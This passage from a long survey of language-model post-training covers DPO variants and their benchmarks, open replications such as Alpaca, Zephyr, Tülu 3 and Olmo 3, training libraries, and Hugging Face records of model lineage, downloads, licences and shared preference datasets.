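Other researchers have kept the fixed data and changed the loss. SimPO, a popular variant from 2024, leaves out the starting model and uses the average log-probability per token, so longer replies gain no automatic advantage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for most developers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF match only under an assumption that is easy to overlook, and proposes another variant. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, that variant scored 25.2 on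 AlpacaEval 2, against 24.6 for DPO, and beat DPO by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that replaces each either-or judgment with a probability from a separate preference model.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives reasons to doubt that any of these changes helps consistently. Li tested plain DPO and 19 alternatives on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with five runs each, on school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. After correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first, with 85.8 percent against 83.9 for DPO.

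The result doesn't prove that the variants perform equally well. The best, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points more than plain DPO, and five runs each are too few to rule out a gain of that size. Li also used published default settings instead of tuning each variant. But the reversal between model sizes is a good reason not to choose a method from small-scale tests alone.

Li's comparison with online reinforcement learning is similarly mixed. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the same models scored 26.6 and 26.5. Some of the GSM8K gap may come from writing answers in the required format. Elsewhere in the study, an untuned 3-billion-parameter model got 63 percent of answers right when the marking program accepted any format, but 11 percent when it required a particular one. Li did not run GRPO on the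 larger models, so the study can't show whether its advantage would have held at those sizes.

### Cost and adoption

Developers choosing a method in 2023 or 2024 had to decide whether PPO's advantage justified its cost. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* suggests PPO for teams that can afford four to eight times the training cost. On the smallest model in Li's study, which had half a billion parameters, the GRPO variant cost 46 times as much as the best fixed-data methods and performed slightly worse. Teams also risked paying for PPO and ending up with a worse model, as happened in Xu and colleagues' first attempt.

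On the broad benchmarks of Ivison and colleagues, DPO scored about a point lower than PPO on average. A team could plausibly gain more than that by putting the resources DPO saved into better comparison data or more experiments. DPO could therefore replace PPO in many recipes without being the better algorithm, because it needed less compute, was hard to get badly wrong on ordinary chat data, and was close enough in quality. The tests can't show that any particular company switched for these reasons. Meta, for instance, cited better results as well as less compute.

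How much DPO saves also depends on what else a developer is doing. Jiang and colleagues describe online reinforcement learning as predominant at the frontier, especially for reasoning and agents. A team that trains on verifiable rewards has to build the software for online reinforcement learning anyway, and reward models are now free to download. *Rufus-Air* took only the prompts from Anthropic's comparisons and scored new replies with one of these reward models, although the full comparisons would have been enough data for DPO.

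Many training recipes now include both DPO and reinforcement learning. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) describe the typical sequence as instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They ran all three stages on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 32 processors. The DPO stage used 260,000 comparisons, and the reinforcement learning stage used 170,000 prompts.

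## Public attempts to reproduce the closed developers' fine-tuning

By the end of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had published the main steps for turning a base model into an assistant, but they kept their models and most of their data private. Universities, volunteers and small companies then tried to get similar results with whatever they could find or afford. Their attempts test how much of the method outsiders can rebuild. Each attempt is easier to interpret if we know where the team got its base model, prompts, answers and, if it used preference training, judgments of which reply was better.

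### Demonstrations without hired writers

OpenAI had paid contractors to write most of its demonstrations. In *Self-Instruct*, published in December 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues had a base model, GPT-3, write them instead. The team wrote 175 example tasks, put eight tasks at a time into GPT-3's prompt, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote answers to the new tasks, and software threw out any instruction too similar to an earlier one. This produced about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples. In a sample of 200, only 54 percent had a valid instruction, input and answer.

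The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples through OpenAI's paid service. On tasks not used in training, the model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, just below the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored so low partly because it seldom stopped after giving an answer. The examples did not come from a stronger model, so the result fits the view that instruction tuning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has.

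OpenAI still had not released the weights, so outsiders needed another base model. In February 2023, Meta began giving researchers the weights of its first Llama models. A month later, Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They reused the 175 tasks from *Self-Instruct* and simplified its procedure, but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write the new tasks and answers. OpenAI had already trained that model with RLHF, so training on its answers could give Alpaca some of the effects of OpenAI's preference training without the Stanford team collecting any comparisons.

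The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and the fine-tuning cost less than $100 and took three hours on eight processors. In a blind test, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's reply 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because the judges had built Alpaca. But the price was low enough for many other groups to try the method.

A team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna at the end of March 2023. The team solved a different problem, the lack of real users' prompts, by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama on about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and posted on a website called ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. In a test the team called "non-scientific", GPT-4 scored both models' replies to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's.

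OpenAssistant, released in April 2023, used only answers written by people. LAION, a German non-profit, recruited more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote both sides of conversations and ranked the replies, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The team used this material for every stage of the InstructGPT pipeline, including a reward model and PPO. The first version of its paper reported that people preferred its 12-billion-parameter assistant to ChatGPT 48.3 percent of the time. The abstract of a later version gives only benchmark gains over the base models. Volunteers could therefore replace paid raters, but they brought their own tastes, and about nine in ten of those who answered a survey were men.

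In *LIMA*, published in May 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested how few demonstrations fine-tuning needed. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples, selecting 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and writing most of the other 250 themselves. On 300 test prompts, raters found LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time and text-davinci-003's 65 percent of the time. They also preferred LIMA's replies more often than those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

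Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in. Their results support this for ordinary requests to a large base model, but are weaker evidence about safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned safety, and LIMA replied safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts.

In all these projects, people or GPT-4 judged short replies to at most a few hundred prompts. Such tests reward a confident, well-organised style, and later experiments on imitation showed that raters could easily mistake style for ability.

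### Preference training becomes public

Of the 2023 projects described so far, only OpenAssistant trained on preference data. The others lacked comparisons between responses, and PPO was hard to run. In May 2023, DPO made it possible to train on preferences without PPO. That autumn UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, supplied the comparisons.

In October 2023, Lewis Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face made Zephyr by combining both methods. They fine-tuned Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model on about 200,000 dialogues generated by ChatGPT, then applied DPO using UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, each with replies from four models. For each prompt, they used the reply that GPT-4 scored highest as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training took a few hours on 16 processors.

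Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates two-turn conversations out of 10, while Meta's Llama 2 assistant, which is ten times larger, scored 6.86. Hugging Face had collected no human comparisons for Zephyr, compared with Meta's 1.4 million for its assistant. But GPT-4 had scored both the training data and the test, so the result may partly reflect how well Zephyr learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. In a shorter training run, the team got 6.64 with instruction tuning alone, 7.00 with DPO added, and 4.76 with DPO but no instruction tuning.

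The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington applied the method to larger models. Their first Tülu project, in June 2023, had compared 12 public instruction datasets and found that none was best for every skill. For Tülu 2, in November 2023, Hamish Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of 326,000 examples and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the MT-Bench score of the 70-billion-parameter model, which was ten times Zephyr's size, from 7.49 to 7.89.

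Later projects shared researchers and training settings with earlier ones. Nathan Lambert co-wrote the Zephyr paper at Hugging Face, joined Ai2, and co-wrote the Tülu 2 paper a few weeks later. Shengyi Huang, another Zephyr co-author, had also joined Ai2 by the time of Tülu 3. Wang, who co-wrote *Self-Instruct*, worked on all three Tülu projects. Zephyr's learning rate for DPO was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of its rate for instruction tuning. Tülu 2 used the same DPO learning rate, as did the smallest Tülu 3 model a year later.

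### Tülu 3: rebuilding a whole recipe

Public recipes still trailed closed ones in mathematics and in following precise instructions. As of November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried to close the gap and published their data, code, settings and failures. They started from the same base models that Meta had used to build its own assistant, Llama 3.1 Instruct. Comparing Tülu 3 with Llama 3.1 Instruct therefore mostly tests post-training.

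**Instruction tuning.** The team reviewed public datasets containing millions of prompts and chose 939,344 for this stage. Of these, 89,982 came from Google's FLAN work, 7,132 from OpenAssistant and 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-4. The team left out the ShareGPT conversations because users had never agreed to their release or their use for training.

The team used GPT-4o to write new problems for skills that public data covered poorly. To keep the problems varied, they gave it short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem to suit each one. GPT-4o also wrote the mathematical solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. The team kept existing answers written by a person or a leading model, and used GPT-4o to replace most of the others.

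Public data also contained test questions. The team compared eight-token sequences in the training prompts and the benchmarks, and removed 11.3 percent of one mathematics dataset because of overlaps with the MATH benchmark. Training on such data may have inflated earlier models' scores.

The team left out parts of the mixture to see what each one did. Without the mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but most other scores hardly changed. A developer who copies the recipe can therefore leave out the safety examples with little effect on the model's other scores.

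To build Tülu 3's preference data, four models from a varied pool replied to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The reply with the highest average became the chosen one, and a lower-rated reply became the rejected one. Some pairs included a reply from Tülu 3's own instruction-tuned model, which improved results. The final sets had 271,409 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

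The team used a version of DPO that divides each reply's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, so that long replies gain less from their length alone. In early tests on UltraFeedback, this version scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The instruction-tuned model scored 55.7 before this training.

The last stage used PPO to train the model on 29,946 prompts whose answers software could check. About half were mathematics problems, and the rest contained conditions such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct answer received 10 points and a wrong one received none. Lambert and colleagues named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", though they cite earlier work that rewarded correct answers in mathematics.

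The table shows the average score after each stage. The averages cover 12 benchmarks for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Parameters | Instruction tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

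DPO produced most of the improvement. Verifiable rewards helped mainly with the skills they targeted, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6. For the largest model, the team used these rewards only on mathematics and stopped after 75 steps for lack of computing power, but the MATH score still rose from 59.9 to 67.3. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety average, however, fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after DPO and to 85.5 after the last stage.

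### How close Tülu 3 came to Meta's assistant

The averages favour Tülu 3 at every size, but the lead depends on very few tests. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3 led by 16.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges chat replies, and by 11.8 on safety. On the other ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 Instruct led by an average of 0.3 points. Tülu 3's average lead could also be due to luck in training. When the team ran the 70-billion-parameter instruction tuning with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, and it kept the best run.

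A second set of tests is more informative because the team did not look at its scores on them while developing the models. Meta's Llama assistant led by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8 billion parameters and by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70 billion. Tülu 3 did better on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but far worse on a mathematics test from DeepMind, where it scored 49.8 to Llama's 62.4 at the larger size. Tülu 3 had learned to write mathematics in the notation the MATH benchmark expects, and it used that notation even when DeepMind's test asked for plain text. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta used any of these tests during development, so the comparison may favour Llama.

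Both assistants also did much worse when prompts contained new kinds of requirements. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model met 82.4 percent of the requirements on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but 24.3 percent on a similar test with different kinds of requirements. Llama's scores were 80.6 and 26.1 percent. Both developers had probably tuned their models to IFEval.

An outside team built Tülu 3 on Meta's base model, using GPT-4o to write and judge much of the data. Tülu 3 came close to the results of Meta's own post-training without collecting human comparisons on Meta's scale. At the largest size, it averaged 80.7, against 81.6 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

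The final runs were cheap. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the three stages and the reward model that initialised PPO's value function took about 860 processor-hours, or roughly $1,700 at $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of experiments and the payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, also gave the team free advice that it calls "extremely useful".

### What did not help

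Several methods that had worked for other developers brought Tülu 3 little or nothing:

- SimPO, a variant of DPO, scored 51.8 and 52.9 with two settings, below the model it started from.
- PPO with a reward model came slightly below DPO. It took 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one for DPO.
- Online DPO brought little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score.
- Rejection sampling, which Meta had used in all six rounds for Llama 3, gained too little for its cost. The team found that public models were often poor at picking the best reply.
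- Pairing the same prompts' replies in new ways expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 comparisons to 383,000 without improving the average.
- Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier.

The methods may still be good despite these failures, because the team tried online DPO only briefly and never tuned its reward model, and Meta had far more human judgments for training its own. But the failures suggest that some of Meta's recipe depended on resources that other teams could not get from the paper. Knowing about them also spares other teams some expensive experiments.

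### Olmo 3 and its own base model

Ai2 also trained base models from scratch, which let it publish the pretraining data. In March 2025 it released Olmo 2 32B, which Ai2 (2025) describes as the first fully open model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from ChatGPT's first months. Developers took more than two years to reach that level with everything public.

Its successor followed on 20 November 2025, according to Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*. In the paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and release the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The main version, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before answering. It went through the same three kinds of training as Tülu 3, with about 2.3 million demonstrations, up to 200,000 comparisons and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

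Most open recipes for reasoning models had skipped preference training, but Ettinger and colleagues kept it and used an unusually simple method to make the comparisons. For each prompt, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen reply, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model's reply was better, so nobody judged the pairs.

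By this stage, Olmo had little left to gain from copying the larger model. More instruction tuning on the chosen replies alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same replies, paired with weak ones, raised it to 72.9. This complicates the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen replies matter most, because here the improvement depended on contrasting them with weak replies.

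DPO and reinforcement learning also worked better together than separately in single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model. The average score was 70.1 after instruction tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. Ai2 continued reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model after the first release, going from 750 steps to 2,300, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 in December. Scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing power and stopped.

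| Benchmark | Instruction tuning | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
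| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

The long run helped most with mathematics, following precise instructions and safety, but it erased all of DPO's gain in chat. Qwen3 remained well ahead in programming and science, though its base model had been trained on about six times as many tokens.

Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. Post-training, including the search for good settings, took about nine of those days, a larger share of the work than it took for InstructGPT.

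### Distance from the best closed models

Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 Think only with other open models. Three months before Olmo 3's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent on AIME 2025, a math competition for school students. Olmo 3.1 scored 78.1 percent. The best closed models are now used for software and research tasks that take many hours, which the tests in the table don't measure. The gap is probably much larger on those tasks than on exam questions.

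Ai2's newest releases have narrower aims. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for researchers with limited computing power. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from a day later, describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters that was trained entirely in simulated search environments.

Other teams now reuse Tülu 3's 2024 recipe as a standard component. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, needed an assistant whose training data was fully known. Its team followed Tülu 3's three stages with permissively licensed data. For reinforcement learning, the team used the same two mathematics datasets as Tülu 3 and Tülu 3's own prompts for precise instruction following.

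Unlike some other open recipes, *Rufus-Air* uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, so that training responds to the model's current replies. It also lowers the scores of overlong replies.

### Training libraries

Most teams that use these methods never write the algorithms themselves. They install an open-source library, add data and change some settings. Four libraries have been especially important:

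- TRL, which Leandro von Werra began in 2020, at first reworked OpenAI's public code for tuning GPT-2 with PPO. Hugging Face now maintains it. It supported DPO within about three months of the paper, and the Zephyr team used it.
- OpenRLHF, by Jian Hu and colleagues, spreads PPO's networks over many processors and sets some of them aside for generating replies.
- verl, from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs PPO, GRPO and related methods on large models.
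- Open Instruct is Ai2's own library for the Tülu and Olmo projects.

Download counts are a poor measure of the training libraries' influence, because automated systems download the same package many times. Technical reports give better evidence of use. *BioAlchemy* (2026), a project by biology specialists, turns biology papers into training questions. It used ByteDance's verl library for both instruction tuning and GRPO, a method from DeepSeek, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba.

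Libraries also spread small improvements. Olmo 3 and *BioAlchemy* changed GRPO in the same three ways. They weight every token equally instead of every reply, allow larger increases in a token's probability than decreases, and no longer divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that had given extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Both credit the same two 2025 papers, one of which, DAPO, used code built on verl.

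Developers also borrowed techniques from one another's libraries. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues adopted OpenRLHF's practice of reserving some processors for generating replies. They also reduced the memory DPO needs. The starting model's probabilities don't change during training, so their library, Open Instruct, calculates them once and stores them instead of keeping that model in memory.

Such engineering can determine whether a small team can use a method. Olmo 3's reasoning replies averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took far more computing than training on them. Ai2's engineers raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second on the same machines, mainly by updating the model without waiting for unfinished replies. This cut a training run from 15 days to 6.

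Shared software also spread mistakes. The Tülu 3 team noticed that its models did worse than ones trained with other software. The main cause was the way Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, averaged the loss. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with a loss of 2 each, and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 1 each. Processed together, they average 110 / 100, or 1.1. If the software processes them separately to save memory and then averages the two results, it gets 1.5, because each token of the short answer now counts nine times as much as each token of the long one. Many projects had unknowingly trained with this error, and it may have affected some published comparisons between methods.

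Companies use these tools too. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Arcee fine-tuned its model on a mixture of public and private data, using a modified version of the open library TorchTitan. It then ran a short stage of reinforcement learning with prime-rl, a library from Prime Intellect. Pretraining had taken up most of Arcee's time on a cluster of 2,048 processors, so ready-made code was useful in the little time left.

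### Borrowed models and borrowed judgment

The table shows whom each project depended on.

| Project | Base model | Main source of answers | Judge of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Meta | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | None |
| Vicuna | Meta | ChatGPT | None |
| OpenAssistant | EleutherAI or Meta | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| LIMA | Meta | Web users and researchers | None |
| Zephyr | Mistral | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
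| Tülu 2 | Meta | People and models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | Meta | People and models, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think | Ai2 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 | None; the larger Qwen3 model's reply wins |

Most of the projects could begin only because Meta or Mistral had released a base model. The choice of base model also affects how well a fine-tuning recipe appears to work. Lambert and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 on the same instruction-tuning data. Qwen scored 49.4 on MATH and Llama scored 31.5, a difference that came from pretraining.

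Outside developers relied on closed models as judges partly for convenience. Lambert and colleagues had five models judge responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a model on each set of judgments. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge and 57.2 with Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it was cheap, fast and easy to use. By late 2024, outsiders could therefore have used Llama instead of an OpenAI model as a judge, though they would still have relied on Meta's preference training.

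The models that write the answers are harder to replace. The Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo 3* describes the recipes for the Think and Instruct versions as distilled from leading open and closed models. Only OpenAssistant and LIMA relied mainly on answers written by people, and both predate reasoning models. The later projects are good evidence that outsiders can build a capable assistant once others exist, but much weaker evidence that the same teams could have built the first one from OpenAI's papers.

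Ettinger and colleagues also had to remove traces of the models that wrote their data. They filtered out demonstrations that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters, or had reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", though such filters remove only the traces a team knows to look for.

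## What records of shared models and datasets show

Developers who share a language model or a training dataset usually upload it to the Hugging Face website, which had almost 1.9 million public models by mid-2025. Each upload has a page where the uploader can name the model or dataset they started from. Researchers can combine these pages with download logs to track fine-tuned models and training data from many more projects than the few that published full accounts of their work.

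### Family trees of models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models. An uploader can tag a model with its *parent*, the model they made it from, and with the type of change. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training. An adapter is a small add-on file that adjusts a model without changing its original parameters. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Merging combines the parameters of several models. Laufer and colleagues followed these tags from parent to child to draw family trees of models.

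IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from it, including 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Some chains of descent elsewhere on the platform run to nearly 40 generations. A large family shows that many people found a model useful, but its size overstates how many of them trained anything, because quantizing a model usually takes no training.

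The researchers also measured how alike related models are by comparing the labels on each model's page, such as its licence, languages, task and software, with more weight given to rare labels. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child.

Random changes would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If a parent has ten labels and each child changes two at random, each child still shares eight with the parent, but the two children usually share only six or seven with each other. If both children change the same two labels in the same way, they share all ten. Siblings can therefore be more alike than parent and child only if developers tend to make the same changes.

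Shared software probably explains part of this. Many training libraries fill in a model's page automatically, so developers who use the same library get some of the same labels. About 30 percent of descendants have pages with phrases such as "automatically generated", and Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only on fine-tuned models and adapters. Because the comparison used labels and page text, it doesn't show whether siblings answer questions or refuse requests in similar ways.

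### Licences and documentation

Parent and child models had different licences in 15 percent of about 320,000 recorded pairs. The changes were mostly from companies' own restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Developers who changed the licence on a model derived from Gemma most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have neither condition. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 percent of changes followed it. If developers had switched licences at random, no order would have fitted much more than half of the changes.

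Some of these switches may break the original developer's terms, and someone who downloads the relabelled model could then break a rule they have never seen. This matters for safety because use restrictions are one of the few controls a developer keeps after releasing a model's weights, and they seem to weaken as people pass the model on. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right.

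On average, a parent's *model card*, the document that describes a model's uses, limits and training, is about twice as long as its child's. About a third of all models have no card, though most of those have no recorded parent or child. Children also list fewer languages than their parents, and the languages they keep or add are mostly English.

### Whose models people download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's own download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Raw download counts are misleading because software does much of the downloading. For instance, automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download a small version of Meta's OPT that few people still use. The team therefore counted at most one download per user per day and left out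 models with fewer than 200 downloads. For its main results, it also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

The table shows the share of downloads by the uploader's location.

| Uploader | Whole period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Organisations in China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Organisations in the United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
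| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Individual users (country withheld) | 38.7% | 33.8% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of model downloads. Among the newer models, DeepSeek had 9.6 percent and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded model.

China's lead over the United States is too small to mean much, because 58 percent of the recent downloads have no country attached. Downloads are also counted by who uploaded the file, not who developed the model. The largest uploader, with 16.4 percent of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models to run on personal computers. Downloads of its copies of Llama or Qwen models count toward an online group rather than the United States or China. The logs are good evidence that DeepSeek and Qwen became major suppliers within about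 a year, but they aren't enough to determine whether more people were using Chinese models than American ones.

Records of parent models give a rough idea of whose models people build on. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used data that Laufer and colleagues collected to study models that handle both images and text, and lists the 15 with the most fine-tuned descendants of the same type. Four Qwen models account for 29 percent of the descendants of those 15, five Google models for 15 percent and one Meta model for 2 percent. A single document-reading model from the Korean company Naver accounts for another 28 percent, so one popular model can shift these figures a lot.

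Longpre and colleagues also hired people to record how a sample of 2,875 of the most downloaded models were trained. Models trained with RLHF made up 0.1 percent of downloads up to 2022 and 4.1 percent in 2025, while the share for models with instruction tuning rose from 0.1 to 6.5 percent. These shares look small partly because Hugging Face also hosts models for images, speech and search, and text generators made up only about 20 percent of the 2025 downloads. The annotators relied on what developers had written down, so the true shares are probably higher.

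Weighted by downloads, licences seem to be getting stricter, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that they get looser between parent models and the models derived from them. Licences that require attribution grew to 3.0 percent of downloads in 2025, and another 3.6 percent went to models whose developers make users accept conditions or share information first. Both findings can be true, because original developers may add conditions that the people who modify their models then drop. Open licences declined only slightly, to 55 percent of downloads in 2025, according to a table by Longpre and colleagues, although they call the decline steep. The share with missing licences changed more clearly, rising from 17 percent up to 2022 to 31 percent in 2025.

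Models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79 percent of downloads in 2022 and about 40 percent in 2025. Part of this fall may come from a change in what people download. In 2022 they mostly downloaded small models for classifying and searching text, such as Google's BERT, while downloads in 2025 included many more image generators and audio models. The drop therefore doesn't show that any particular developer became more secretive.

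### What weights spread that papers do not

People who download a finished assistant get the results of RLHF without having to carry it out or understand it. Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, comes with the effects of Meta's six rounds of preference training. Users don't get the comparisons, the instructions to annotators or the results of failed experiments, and they can't recover these from the weights.

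Much of this spread happens through people who only repackage models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 35 gigabytes at four bits, so the smaller version can run on far cheaper machines. Models reduced in this way, called quantized models, made up almost none of the downloads up to 2022 but 12 percent in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Two of the ten most downloaded recent models were four-bit copies of small assistants, one from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen2.5. An online group made both copies, which required no preference data or reinforcement learning.

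Models derived from a parent also tend to keep its abilities. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which test questions 2,934 public models would answer correctly. Their method gives each model a list of numbers that summarises its strengths and penalises large differences between the lists of a parent and its child. On some benchmarks, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored parentage. One of those methods already used the models' size and architecture, so parentage adds information beyond these. But a child gets both its parent's pretraining and post-training, and the study doesn't separate the two.

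A company that knows how to run preference training can apply it to a new base model, choose its own standards and correct mistakes. A company that has only the weights of another developer's assistant must wait for that developer's next release or learn the method itself. Corrections also spread poorly, because copies already downloaded keep a flaw even if the original developer fixes it in a later version. The number of a model's descendants therefore indicates how far its behaviour may have spread, but it is a poor guide to how many organisations could produce that behaviour themselves.

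### Two shared sets of preferences

A preference dataset gives a developer more to work with than a paper but less than trained weights. Someone else has already judged which replies are better, but the developer still has to do the training. Two of the most influential have been Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), and UltraFeedback, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023.

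| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 160,000 comparisons | Over 60,000 prompts, with four replies each |
| Source of prompts | Crowdworkers talking to a model | Existing public datasets |
| Source of replies | Anthropic's own models | 17 different models |
| Judge | Crowdworkers in the United States | GPT-4 |
| Some later uses | Llama 2, the first tests of DPO, *Rufus-Air* | Zephyr, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 |

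Each record in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has two replies to the same conversation and a crowdworker's choice between them, based on either helpfulness or harmlessness. Developers have used different parts of these records. For example, Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on the crowdworkers' choices, while the *Rufus-Air* team kept only the prompts. Counting both as reuse of one dataset would hide that, of the two, only Llama 2 learned from the crowdworkers' preferences.

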